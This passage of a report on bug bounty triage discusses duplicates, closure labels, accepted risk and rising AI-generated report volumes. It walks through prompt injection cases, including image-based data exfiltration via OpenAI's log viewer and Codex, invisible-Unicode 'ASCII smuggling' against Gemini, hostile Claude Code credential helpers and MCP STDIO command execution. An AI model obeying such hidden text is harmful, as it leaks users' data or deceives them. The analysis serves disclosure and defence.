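Prompt injection reports are harder to sort. Suppose one researcher reports that hidden text in a project file makes an assistant run a command, and another reports that hidden text on a web page makes it send an email. If the root cause is that the model obeys text written by strangers, the reports are duplicates, but so are almost all other prompt injection reports. If the root cause is a missing confirmation step, the reports describe two separate flaws, because one step is missing before commands and another before emails. The one-fix test supports the narrower description, because no company has a single fix that stops a model from obeying text written by strangers.

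A company that labels a report a duplicate before it has a fix is predicting that the fix will cover that report. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 warned that reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt would probably be duplicates, which depended on the coming repair covering them. If one of those attacks still works after the repair, the prediction was wrong and the report described a separate flaw.

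### What a second discovery suggests about attackers

A duplicate is bad news for the researcher who filed it, but it means that two people have found the flaw. A third person who finds it may not report it.

Atefi and colleagues offer the best evidence on how often this happens, based on 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 about Firefox from 2012 to 2022. They counted a duplicate as an independent rediscovery only if a different person had filed it, and they excluded cases in which Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had opened a new report to replace an incomplete one.

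In the versions that ordinary people use, 8.6% of Chromium flaws and 9.3% of Firefox flaws were rediscovered at least once. In development versions, which mainly testers use, the rates were 4.3% for Chromium and 12.4% for Firefox. These rates also depend on how many people were looking and how long each flaw stayed open. Chromium's developers fixed flaws in development versions in 12 days on average, so others had little time to find them.

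To allow for this, the study estimated the chance of a rediscovery on each day after the first report, using only flaws that were still unfixed. If 1,000 flaws were unfixed on day ten and someone else reported two of them that day, the chance for day ten would be 0.2%. The chance was highest in the first few days, fell quickly, then levelled off into a long tail. Atefi and colleagues conclude that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find and the rest can stay hidden for a long time. They also considered whether researchers were saving up flaws in development versions to earn more after release, which would also bunch the reports together, but found nothing in the reward rules to encourage this.

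A flaw with one duplicate is therefore more likely than average to be reported again. To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose one person has found 100 flaws. Ten are easy, and any other competent searcher has a 50% chance of finding each of them. The other 90 are hard, with a 1% chance each. A second searcher would find about six of the 100, including about five easy ones. The chance that this searcher finds a flaw picked at random from the 100 is therefore about 6%, but if they do find it, the chance that a third searcher also finds it is above 40%.

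That next searcher might be an attacker, but attackers don't look for the same things as bounty hunters. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. These are minimum figures because they include only exploitation that someone had noticed and recorded. All 37 Chromium flaws affected released versions, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports, and the exploited flaws were also more severe. The numbers are too small to support many further conclusions, and a 9% rediscovery rate among people who file reports doesn't mean there is a 9% chance that an attacker knows about a flaw.

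A match with an internal finding is weaker evidence than a match between two outsiders, because staff may have tools and documents that nobody else has. It still shows that someone without those advantages could find the flaw. If the flaw hasn't been fixed, either kind of duplicate is a reason to fix it sooner.

The browser data end in September 2022, before AI models could do much of this work. David and Gervais tested three models on six flaws, giving each model the file that contained the flaw and three tries to find it. The models found the right flaw in 6 of 54 attempts. Four of those successes were the same FreeBSD flaw, and three flaws were never found, which fits the idea that only a small pool of flaws is easy to find. These results are already dated, and those for Claude Opus 4.7 may belong to an older model, because the paper's methods section gives a May 2025 identifier for it.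 If many people now run similar models on the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws more often than people working by hand, so both duplicate reports and rediscoveries by attackers should become more common.

### How a company could show that it was first

The simplest remedy is to tell the researcher more. HackerOne encourages companies to link a duplicate to the original submission or to give details of the original discovery. When the company found the flaw itself, the useful details would be the date of the ticket, whether the flaw is still open and, if not, the first fixed version. Anthropic gave journalists most of this information in the sandbox case. Including it in every duplicate closure would take little effort, although a company might reasonably withhold technical details until it has released a fix.

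Adding the researcher to the original report goes further, because they can compare the two findings and follow the repair. But another person then learns exactly how an unfixed flaw works, and the first reporter may not want a competitor reading their methods. The option is designed for reports on the platform, so a company would have to take an extra step to share an internal ticket.

Neither remedy helps a researcher who thinks the company has invented the date, but a hash commitment can. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text that gives it too. A company can publish the hash of a finding without revealing the finding. When it later releases the text, anyone can compute the hash and check that it matches.

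Suppose the company in Ines's case had published the hash of its internal ticket on 10 February. When it closed her report in March, it could have sent her the ticket's text. She would have hashed the text, found the hash in a copy of the February list and known the text was at least that old. The company should add random characters to the text before hashing it and reveal them later. Otherwise, anyone could guess the text of a short ticket and confirm the guess by hashing it.

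Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger of this kind for flaws that its models find in other people's open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it had 7,349 entries. An entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the project's maintainers. It then also shows the status, the discovery date and estimates of severity. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays with a note, which makes it harder to publish hashes of many guesses and quietly remove the wrong ones.

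Anthropic takes the "date committed" in its ledger from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the finding existed by the time the hash became public, so an archived copy of the page is better evidence than the date beside the entry.

A commitment also can't establish whether two flaws are the same. A company could hash a ticket that said only "the network filter has weaknesses" and later produce it against any report about the filter. The proof is of little use unless the text is specific enough for someone to apply the one-fix test. A hash doesn't show whether a fix exists either, so a company could prove it had known about a flaw for a year without having fixed it.

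Anthropic's ledger does not cover flaws in its own products, so it could not have helped with Guan's report. In that case, the public commit served a similar purpose, and Guan accepted the dates. Commitments would be most useful in cases like Ines's, where the flaw is still open, so the company has no public fix to cite. Researchers can use commitments too. If Ines had published a hash of her report before sending it, she could later have proved that she had the finding by then, but not that the company lacked it.

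## Reports closed as informative, not applicable or out of scope

Closing a report as Informative, Not Applicable or Out of Scope usually means someone has decided the programme doesn't need to treat it as a vulnerability. Unlike a duplicate closure, this decision doesn't depend on who reported the issue first. The reason for the decision matters, and so does whether the person who made it knew enough about the product.

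### What each label is for

Suppose a researcher finds that the shoe shop's chat assistant will recite its standing instructions to anyone who asks. The report is accurate, but the instructions contain nothing secret, so the shop closes it as Informative. A second researcher reports that the assistant gave out another customer's address. The street doesn't exist and the model made up the address, so the shop closes the report as Not Applicable. A third researcher phones an employee, pretends to work at head office and gets them to reveal a password. The weakness is real, but the shop's rules exclude tricks played on staff, so the shop closes the report as Out of Scope.

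A company can have good reasons to exclude real weaknesses. Anthropic excludes social engineering, physical intrusion and denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), and testing for any of these could itself do harm. Other exclusions, such as those for missing best practices without a working attack, mainly save staff time. A triager can close an excluded report without finding out whether the flaw is real, and may also misread the exclusion. One disputed example is a report about Claude's Files API, which Anthropic closed as out of scope.

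Intigriti and HackerOne use different rules for these labels. Intigriti's *Submission lifecycle* reserves Informative for useful information that doesn't describe a distinct, exploitable vulnerability. Its Not Applicable label covers incorrect claims, behaviour that staff can't reproduce, and behaviour that isn't a security problem for that product. HackerOne has no Out of Scope label, and companies there often use Informative for both out-of-scope reports and accepted risk, so the label alone doesn't show whether anyone assessed the flaw.

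People can disagree about whether an accurate report describes something that needs fixing. Bugcrowd gives an example from its own website, where someone reported that spammers could abuse the links researchers can put in their public profiles. Bugcrowd already told search engines to ignore the links and hid each profile until its owner had submitted a valid report, so it did not change the feature. This could be called an accepted risk or a feature working as intended, and Bugcrowd notes that the difference can matter to a customer for legal or compliance reasons.

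The label also affects the researcher's reputation on HackerOne, where a Resolved report adds seven points, an Informative one adds none, and a Not Applicable one subtracts five. A triager who thinks an honest researcher is mistaken may therefore choose Informative to spare them the penalty, which would make the label even less precise.

The explanation sent with the closure is usually more useful than the label. Bugcrowd tells companies to cite the line of their rules that puts a report out of scope, and HackerOne asks them to describe why a report was invalid. A researcher who gets a specific reason can check it, or at least knows what to dispute.

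### PromptArmor and OpenAI's log viewer

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can read their applications' past conversations in a log viewer on OpenAI's website. PromptArmor, a firm that studies threats to AI products, found that the viewer loaded images embedded in the model's answers. A prompt injection could use such an image to send a customer's private data to an attacker when a developer opened the log, even if the application had blocked the answer.

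According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, the firm submitted its report through Bugcrowd on 17 November 2025, supplied reproduction steps three days later, and answered further questions on 24, 25 and 26 November. The report was closed as Not Applicable on 4 December. PromptArmor then published its findings so that OpenAI's customers could take precautions. After seeing the article, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, and on 22 January 2026 it reopened the report and said a fix was under way.

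According to PromptArmor, OpenAI said its staff never saw the original report because Bugcrowd had triaged it. This is plausible, given how platform triage works. But OpenAI chose to outsource its triage, and its customers bore the risk when Bugcrowd made a mistake. For the seven weeks between closure and reopening, the report's label wrongly suggested that OpenAI's product had no flaw.

PromptArmor partly excuses the mistake, saying that prompt injections are hard to fit into existing categories of vulnerability. This attack involved a stranger's text, a developer's application and OpenAI's viewer, and a triager might have blamed the text or the application. But OpenAI owned the viewer, which was ordinary web software, and could stop it from loading images from unknown addresses.

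OpenAI had also dealt with this type of leak before. Willison's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023) described a check that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT to decide whether an image was safe to load. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* warns that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about its defences against such leaks and so might not use them. An outside triager might not know this history either, so a company's own staff have good reason to check some of the reports a platform rejects.

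In a later case, PromptArmor told OpenAI in April 2026 that a prompt injection could make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, leak a user's emails through an image. OpenAI fixed the flaw, according to PromptArmor's *Codex for everything exfiltrates connected data* (2026).

### Stray answers that belonged to nobody

In the second case, a pseudonymous researcher emailed OpenAI on 29 May 2025 and mistakenly reported that its systems were showing them answers meant for other users. The researcher had been sending long recordings to OpenAI's transcription service. Instead of transcripts, the service sometimes returned fluent answers in several languages to questions the researcher had never asked.

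One answer was a detailed financial analysis of an obscure company in Kazakhstan. When the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without a web search, it replied that it didn't have the figures. The researcher concluded that the analysis came from another user's session, in which the model could search the web.

OpenAI sent an automatic acknowledgement but no other reply, even after a reminder on 10 June. On 15 July the researcher published a warning without technical details, and OpenAI's security team responded the next day. It said the answers contained no other user's data. The cause was a bug in the service. When a recording exceeded a limit on tokens, the small units into which a model's input is divided, the service discarded the whole recording without reporting an error, so the model received an empty input.

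A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each to be a likely continuation of the text so far. With no input, its first token is close to random, but each later one has to fit what came before, so the result can read like a sensible reply to someone. OpenAI pointed out that anyone could see this by running an openly available model with no input.

The researcher accepted the explanation and apologised. A second look showed that most of the figures in the company analysis were suspiciously round and didn't match public filings. Checking the figures was a much better test than questioning ChatGPT, because a model can invent figures for a company whether or not it has had access to the real ones.

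The researcher had found a real bug, but not a vulnerability that exposed anyone's data. The report came by email and has no public closing label, but Informative would have suited it because the report led OpenAI to a fault worth fixing. The researcher wrote that OpenAI had confirmed a fix was already live, but an OpenAI employee wrote publicly that the team was still working on one. OpenAI could have avoided the public alarm by sending its explanation in June.

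Invented and leaked personal data can look the same to the person reading them, so a company can't assume that every report of exposed data has the same explanation. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) calls this "hallucination–breach ambiguity" and describes a report that ChatGPT had exposed other people's personal and health data. After initial difficulties with triage, the report was reopened and validated. OpenAI's programme gave it Bugcrowd's top priority rating, paid $2,000 and marked it Resolved.

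An outsider can sometimes settle the matter by checking whether the details are true and private, but this may mean looking further into a stranger's data. The company is better placed to check because it can examine the model's input and compare the output with other users' sessions. If it closes such a report, it should tell the researcher whether it made these checks.

### Phoenix Security and Claude Code

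In the third case, the company and the researcher agree on much of what the product does but disagree about whether that behaviour is a vulnerability. Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026. Phoenix Security, which sells vulnerability management software, began analysing the code with AI tools that evening. It narrowed about 100 hypotheses to three places where it said the user's computer could run an attacker's text as a command.

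One place was an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. Another was the name of a file the user opened in an editor. The third was a helper, a command listed in Claude Code's settings that fetches the user's login credentials. Phoenix considered the helper the most dangerous because whoever wrote that setting could choose the command that ran.

Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons for closing two of the reports as Informative. On the environment variable report, Anthropic said that an attacker who could set such variables on someone's machine must already be able to run code there, so "no security boundary is crossed". On the helper report, it said the feature was "working as designed". Claude Code normally asks users whether they trust a project before it uses that project's helpers. It skips the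 question in non-interactive mode, which is meant for scripts and other automated jobs, and Anthropic holds that whoever starts it in that mode has vouched for the project. Phoenix does not report a separate closure for the file name flaw.

On 6 April, the security firm VulnCheck published a CVE record for each of the three findings. VulnCheck is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which means it can assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. A week later, *CVE-2026-35022 Detail*, in the United States' national vulnerability database (NVD), showed the helper record marked as disputed, meaning that someone contested its validity. The record still carried VulnCheck's critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

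On 29 May, VulnCheck withdrew all three records by marking them as rejected. Its reasons appear in the official entries for two of them, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) and VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), and in a tracker's copy of the third, Arawa's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026).

| CVE identifier | Where the attacker's text enters | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35020 | Environment variable | An attacker who controls arbitrary variables has access equivalent to running code |
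| CVE-2026-35021 | File name | Normal use of Claude Code can't trigger the affected code |
| CVE-2026-35022 | Credential helper in the settings | Anthropic documents the behaviour and warns users to run this mode only in trusted directories |

Not all other databases fully updated their records. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) still listed the helper record as disputed in July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the reason for rejection but still displays a severity of High, so someone who looks only at the score could easily think the record is still valid.

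### Does an attacker who controls the settings gain anything?

One way to judge Anthropic's argument is to compare what an attacker can do before and after the attack. Suppose a thief picks up Ines's unlocked laptop and changes her Claude Code settings so that the program runs a hostile command. The thief could have typed that command directly, so changing the settings didn't let them do anything new.

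Now suppose Ines runs an open-source project where anyone can propose changes. Her build server tests each change automatically and starts Claude Code in non-interactive mode to review it. A stranger proposes a change that includes a settings file with a hostile helper. The attack is a large gain for the stranger, who could previously only send Ines text and can now run a command on a server that may hold the project's passwords.

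Phoenix bases its argument about the helper on this second situation, and it is right that the attacker gains something. The remaining dispute is about who has to prevent the attack. Anthropic replies that Ines shouldn't have started this mode on a stranger's files. VulnCheck rejected the record for a similar reason, relying on the warning in Claude Code's help text rather than on a finding that the attack is harmless.

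A warning is a reasonable answer if users can easily act on it. Ines could run the tool only on changes she has read, but that would defeat much of the purpose of an automatic reviewer. Phoenix suggested one option to turn helpers off and another to accept only a settings file with a known hash. Either would let Ines keep the automatic review while blocking the stranger's helper. Phoenix also advises users to generate the settings from a trusted source and to supply credentials without a helper.

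Anthropic compared its helper with the one in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, which also runs a command to fetch credentials. Phoenix Security accepts the comparison in *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026) but lists seven CVE identifiers for credential flaws in Git and related tools since 2020. These are weaker support than they seem, because they mostly concern hostile web addresses or special characters that confused a legitimate helper, whereas in Phoenix's attack the attacker chooses the helper command. A better objection to the comparison is that copying a Git project can bring along a Claude Code settings file but not the owner's Git configuration.

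Phoenix's argument about environment variables is weaker. Phoenix lists ways to set a variable without already running code, including through a build server's configuration or a file of variables in a shared project. But someone who can edit a build server's instructions can often add a command directly. Someone who can set any variable can often make other programs load hostile code, so fixing Claude Code would still leave them other ways to attack. The argument would be stronger for an attacker who could set only the variable that Claude Code mishandled.

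The tests also support the three findings to different degrees. Phoenix tested the file name flaw in a reconstruction of the code, which can't show that users of the real program would reach the flaw, and VulnCheck rejected the record because users wouldn't reach it. For the helper, Phoenix ran Claude Code 2.1.91 on 3 April and sent data to a listener it controlled. But in the published test, Phoenix supplied the hostile setting itself when it started the program. The test showed that a helper can run any command, which Anthropic had never denied, but it didn't show that a stranger could supply the setting through a proposed change.

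The label "informative" fairly describes Anthropic's position on the helper, because the report was accurate but the company did not regard the behaviour as a vulnerability. Neither that label nor the rejected CVE record means that Anthropic changed the behaviour. Phoenix's warning is still relevant to anyone who runs the tool automatically on outsiders' changes.

### The growing number of reports

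Triagers have to make these judgements while reading far more reports than they used to. The Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026) reports that HackerOne's submissions rose 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share that described legitimate vulnerabilities stayed at 25%. If a company used to receive 100 reports a month and its intake grew at the same rate, it would now receive 44 valid reports instead of 25, and 132 invalid ones instead of 75. Its staff would have less time to find the real flaws among them.

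Bugcrowd's submissions rose more sharply, more than quadrupling over three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false positives or poor AI-generated reports, according to the same article. A rise over three weeks may be temporary, whereas HackerOne's figure covers a full year.

The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that paying for reports can lower their quality. The share of reports to its bounty that were confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% by 2025, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and returned to HackerOne in March to take reports without paying for them. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's maintainer writes that junk reports had stopped being a problem, although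 reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the payments probably removed a reason to send guesses, but AI tools were improving over the same months and may explain part of the change.

Platforms and companies have also started to limit how many reports researchers can submit. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* restricts researchers whose accuracy over the previous 90 days is below 50%, though only in the paid programmes that Bugcrowd manages. If wrongly rejected reports count against a researcher, mistakes in triage could prevent that person from reporting the next flaw.

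Apple limits how many reports one researcher can have open. The limit is meant to hold back bad reports, but it has also delayed a serious one. TechSpot describes a seven-person team at the security firm Bynario that reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025, then found more than 50 in three weeks in 2026 with ChatGPT's help. Apple's limit initially blocked the team when it tried to report five of them. One of the flaws could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Researchers can ask Apple for a higher limit, and Apple has since contacted Bynario.

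Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). Companies traditionally owed researchers a prompt reply and public credit in return for a rare insight and for keeping it confidential until a fix was ready. Valsorda argues that the insight and the confidentiality are now worth little, because maintainers and attackers can both run AI models that find flaws as well as almost any researcher. In his view, the bottleneck is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger's report does little to help with that.

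Valsorda was uncomfortable with this conclusion. A few days earlier, he had argued that curl was going too far by closing its reporting channels for a month. By the time he published the essay, he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

His argument is strongest for open-source software, because maintainers, researchers and attackers can all run models on the same code. It is less convincing for a flaw like the one in OpenAI's log viewer. OpenAI had the code and some of the world's best models, but an outsider noticed that an answer blocked in one product could still do harm in another. A working demonstration in a report also reduces the triage left to do.

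Even if Valsorda is right that insight is now easy to come by, wrongly closing a report can still do damage, because an attacker may find the flaw before the company rediscovers it with its own tools.

### What a small error rate does

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 describe real flaws. Its triagers correctly identify 90% of the reports that describe real flaws and 90% of those that don't.

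| | Real flaw | No real flaw | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sent on to the company's security team | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Closed | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 5 of the 860 closed reports, or about 0.6%, describe a real flaw, so the company could truthfully say that more than 99% of its closures were correct. But those 5 are among just 50 real flaws reported, so a researcher who reports a real flaw has a 10% chance of having the report wrongly closed.

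More than two-thirds of the 140 reports the security team receives are still wrong, so the team has to check them all again. After a few weeks of this, staff may become quicker to dismiss reports and so miss more real flaws.

The share of reports that are real also affects how many closed reports describe real flaws. At HackerOne's 25%, the same triagers would close 700 reports, 25 of which would describe real flaws. Each real report would still have a 10% chance of being wrongly closed, but there would be more real reports.

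A second triager could reread all 860 closed reports. If they were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, they would catch four or five of the real flaws and wrongly reopen about 86 other reports. In practice, two people with the same training and instructions would often make the same mistake, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

Appeals would take less work. If all five researchers with real flaws appealed, along with one in ten of the others, the second triager would have about 91 reports to read instead of 860. An appeal helps only if it reaches someone whose knowledge differs from the first triager's. PromptArmor answered several rounds of questions before its report was closed, but OpenAI confirmed the flaw only after its own staff read the published article.

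### What researchers said about disputes

Researchers were complaining about triage long before AI-generated reports became common. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bounty hunters to list what affected their work, asked 159 to rate the importance of each factor, and then interviewed 24. They collected the first answers in 2019 and recruited the second group partly from people with public reports in early 2020, so their results are from around that time.

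Slow or missing replies were the hunters' biggest challenge, followed closely by dissatisfaction with the replies they got. In the interviews, 16 of the 24 hunters recalled disagreeing with a programme's evaluation of a flaw, usually over whether it counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Eight said programme staff had misunderstood reports, and five suspected that companies might deceive researchers to avoid paying them. Six said that hunters' reports were sometimes unclear.

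These numbers don't measure how often companies make the wrong decision. Akgul and colleagues warn that the counts can't measure how common an experience is, because each interviewee discussed only some of the topics. The study also includes only the hunters' accounts. Even with good triage, many hunters would remember a wrongful closure. If a company wrongly closed 1% of valid reports, someone who had submitted 100 valid reports would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful closure.

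Hunters can ask the platform to mediate, but it generally can't overrule the company. Eight interviewees were negative about mediation and five were positive. Some valued a mediator who could explain a flaw's impact to a manager without technical training, while others thought platforms favoured the companies that pay them. Hunters rated triage by platform staff the least useful platform feature in the survey, although five interviewees described good experiences with it. Two interviewees said they might not report a potential flaw if they expected an argument about scope.

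Public cases give a distorted picture of how often closures are wrong. Researchers have a strong reason to publish when they think a company has made a mistake, or when the company later reverses its decision, as GitHub did on a report about its Copilot agent. Such a reversal is also more newsworthy than a correct rejection. Researchers who realise that the triager was right usually don't publish. The empty-input case is public mainly because the researcher published before getting an answer.

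Public complaints can greatly overstate how often companies wrongly close reports. In the example with 1,000 reports, suppose two of the five researchers whose reports of real flaws were closed complain publicly, as do four of the 855 whose reports were closed correctly. A third of the public complaints would then concern wrongful closures, even though only 0.6% of all closures were wrongful. Some wrongful closures also stay hidden, because the researcher gives up or has agreed to keep the report confidential. To measure the error rate, someone with access to a company's records would have to re-examine a random sample of its closed reports.

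## Risk that companies knowingly leave in place

Companies sometimes close an accurate report because they have decided to leave the product as it is. This differs from closing a report by mistake, as a triager did with PromptArmor's report about the log viewer. In that case, nobody at OpenAI had decided that the leak was tolerable.

Residual risk is the risk that a flaw still poses, whether or not the company has done anything about it. Every product has some, if only from flaws that nobody has found yet. Accepted risk is residual risk that the company knows about and has decided to leave in place. An outsider can often see that a risk remains but not whether the company decided to accept it.

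### Intended, tolerated or reduced

Suppose a shoe shop lets anyone look up an order by typing the order number and the customer's surname. The parcel label shows both. A neighbour takes in a parcel for Marta, uses the details on the label to look up her order, and finds out that she spent £240 on silver boots. A researcher reports this weakness to the shop.

The shop might reply that the lookup works as intended, because relatives often collect parcels for each other. It might agree that neighbours can snoop but decide that requiring a login would drive away too many customers. Or it might hide the price but still show the boots.

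The neighbour still learns something in all three cases. But if the shop calls the lookup intended, it records no risk, and nobody has a reason to revisit the question. If it admits and tolerates the risk, somebody has judged its size and can revise that judgement, for instance when a burglar starts using the lookup to find expensive purchases. If it hides the price, it has mitigated the risk, and it may be tempted to close the report as Resolved although part of the problem remains.

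GitHub's policy is a clear example of tolerating a risk, because it describes some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. OpenAI's work on prompt injection, described below, is an example of reducing one. Google's and Anthropic's answers in the two disputed cases are harder to classify as either.

### Who may accept a risk that falls on users

In this example, the shop decides to accept the risk and Marta bears the embarrassment. Companies have to make many decisions like this, since no product would be released if every customer had to approve every weakness. Still, accepting a risk to the company's own money is different from accepting a risk to customers' private lives. Customers have accepted the risk themselves only if they know about it and can realistically avoid it.

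OpenAI has partly told users about the risk. Its Atlas browser includes an agent that can click and type on websites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises people to keep the agent logged out where they can, to check what it asks them to confirm, and to give it narrow instructions. Someone who reads this and keeps using the agent has knowingly accepted part of the risk, though most users probably don't read the company's security posts.

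People who never use Atlas can be affected too. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical examples, a hostile email makes the agent forward the user's tax documents to an attacker. Those documents might also describe a spouse who has never heard of Atlas. OpenAI can reasonably decide that the feature is worth offering, but it can't claim everyone exposed to the risk has agreed to it.

### Gemini and invisible characters

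Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character computers use, includes some characters that most screens don't display but a language model may still be able to read. An attacker can use them to hide text for the model in a message that looks short and ordinary to a person. This technique is known as ASCII smuggling, and it has the same effect as the white text on the turnip page.

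Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security firm FireTail, tested ASCII smuggling on six assistants in 2025. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked the attack, while Grok, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini did not, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. Gemini was the most worrying of the three because it could read people's email and calendars. Markopoulos sent a calendar invitation that looked normal on screen, but Gemini named a false organiser when it described the meeting. The attack could also make Gemini give a false link. In another example, hidden text in a product review led a model to recommend a scam website in its summary.

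FireTail reported the ASCII smuggling attack on Gemini to Google on 18 September 2025 and got a "no action" reply, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw that could send your* (2025) covered the refusal on 8 October. Google argued that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*), which means tricking a person into doing something harmful, and that changing Gemini would not protect users from that. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, replied that removing a way to trick people does make them safer, and suggested that organisations consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Google Calendar.

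Google therefore denied that this was a security flaw but accepted that the attack could deceive people. That fits the rules of its AI bug bounty, which seem to exclude prompt injections that only change what the model writes.

FireTail also warned that hidden instructions in an email could make Gemini search the inbox for sensitive information. This would be much worse than social engineering, because the victim wouldn't have to believe anything. But the calendar demonstration didn't show this; it changed only what Gemini told the user. FireTail has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it has built a detector for these attacks.

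In January 2026, FireTail tested a related technique that hides text behind an emoji. Its *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) lists Gemini as vulnerable and Grok as vulnerable on the second attempt, while ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant resisted. Google was apparently still not removing hidden text in general, but the test can't show whether Google had dealt with the original characters.

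### How the Model Context Protocol starts local programs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, such as a company's database. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in December 2025. An application can use MCP to reach a tool on another machine. It can also start a small program on its own machine and exchange text with it, using a method called STDIO. To start the program, the application passes a command to an MCP library, which runs the command.

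OX Security, which sells software security products, found that many applications let other people choose the command. It first noticed this in GPT Researcher, a tool that let users set up their own MCP server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that when OX's researchers supplied a command unrelated to MCP, they got an error message, but the command had already run on the machine hosting the tool. The researchers traced the behaviour to MCP's official libraries and asked Anthropic to change them.

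OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* says Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected", and didn't object to publication. OX also says Anthropic considers the design a "secure default", but that phrase is OX's summary. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw that Anthropic calls a* treats "expected" as the only word Anthropic had put on record. However, ITPro quotes a longer reply to OX, in which Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reply makes sense for coding assistants, where an attack works by changing a settings file, but not for GPT Researcher, where the attacker didn't need to change a file on anyone's computer.

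Nine days after OX first contacted it in January 2026, Anthropic updated MCP's security policy to say that developers should use STDIO adapters with caution. OX's researchers said the update "didn't fix anything", and they published their findings on 15 April. VentureBeat reported that the protocol itself had not changed by 1 May.

Like Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, whose software connects models to other programs, described the behaviour as expected, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability*. An article on longform.social also lists projects from AWS and NVIDIA among those whose maintainers either call it intended or rely on other controls. The position is therefore common among people who know the software well. This is weaker evidence that they are right, since all of them would have extra work to do if they were wrong.

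OX's list of the resulting flaws in other products has ten entries, two of which give the same CVE identifier for different products. Three entries are marked as patched, one as a warning and six only as reported. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that more than ten high and critical vulnerabilities were patched, but OX's list doesn't support that.

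OX's larger numbers are weaker evidence than its tests on live services. It found about 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with STDIO active, and extrapolated from those to 200,000 vulnerable installations. Its figure of 150 million counts downloads, and one developer can download a library many times. That figure also includes applications in which only the developer ever writes the command, so no stranger can exploit them. In the live tests, OX's researchers ran commands on six services, all with paying customers.

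### The "expected behaviour" argument

The case for leaving such behaviour alone can be set out as four premises:

1. The behaviour is documented.
2. The user chose to trust the input.
3. A change would break legitimate uses.
4. Those who build on the product are better placed to guard against the attack.

The conclusion is that the company doesn't need to change the product. Neither Google nor Anthropic made the argument in exactly this form, and Google used only part of it. The first two premises support the claim that there is no vulnerability. The other two are reasons to leave the product alone even if there is one. A company that has shown only that its manual mentions the behaviour has therefore done little to support the conclusion.

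#### Documentation

The first premise fits MCP well. STDIO exists to start local programs, and the setting that OX objected to is called "command". Even the late error message, which OX presents as alarming, is expected, because the library has to start a program before it can check whether the program supports MCP.

MCP's developers had also written about the danger before OX contacted Anthropic. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) warned that attackers could spread hostile commands inside the settings for MCP tools. The proposal, which has since become a final rule, requires any application with one-click installation to show the exact command and get the user's approval. It also lists the remaining risks more plainly than most companies do: users may approve a bad command anyway, attackers may disguise one, and applications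 may implement the rule badly.

But that rule is about people installing tools on their own computers. The caution about STDIO adapters came only after OX's report, so it couldn't have helped someone who in 2025 built a web form for choosing commands.

Documentation would help Gemini's users much less, because even those who knew that Gemini could read invisible text couldn't tell which invitations contained it.

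#### Trust

The second premise, like Phoenix Security's findings, can be tested by asking what the attacker gains. Anthropic's model assumes the attacker gains nothing because, as VentureBeat explains it, anyone who can write to the MCP settings is by definition allowed to run commands on that machine. In its security policy, the Model Context Protocol project applies similar reasoning to the local program itself, which "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run".

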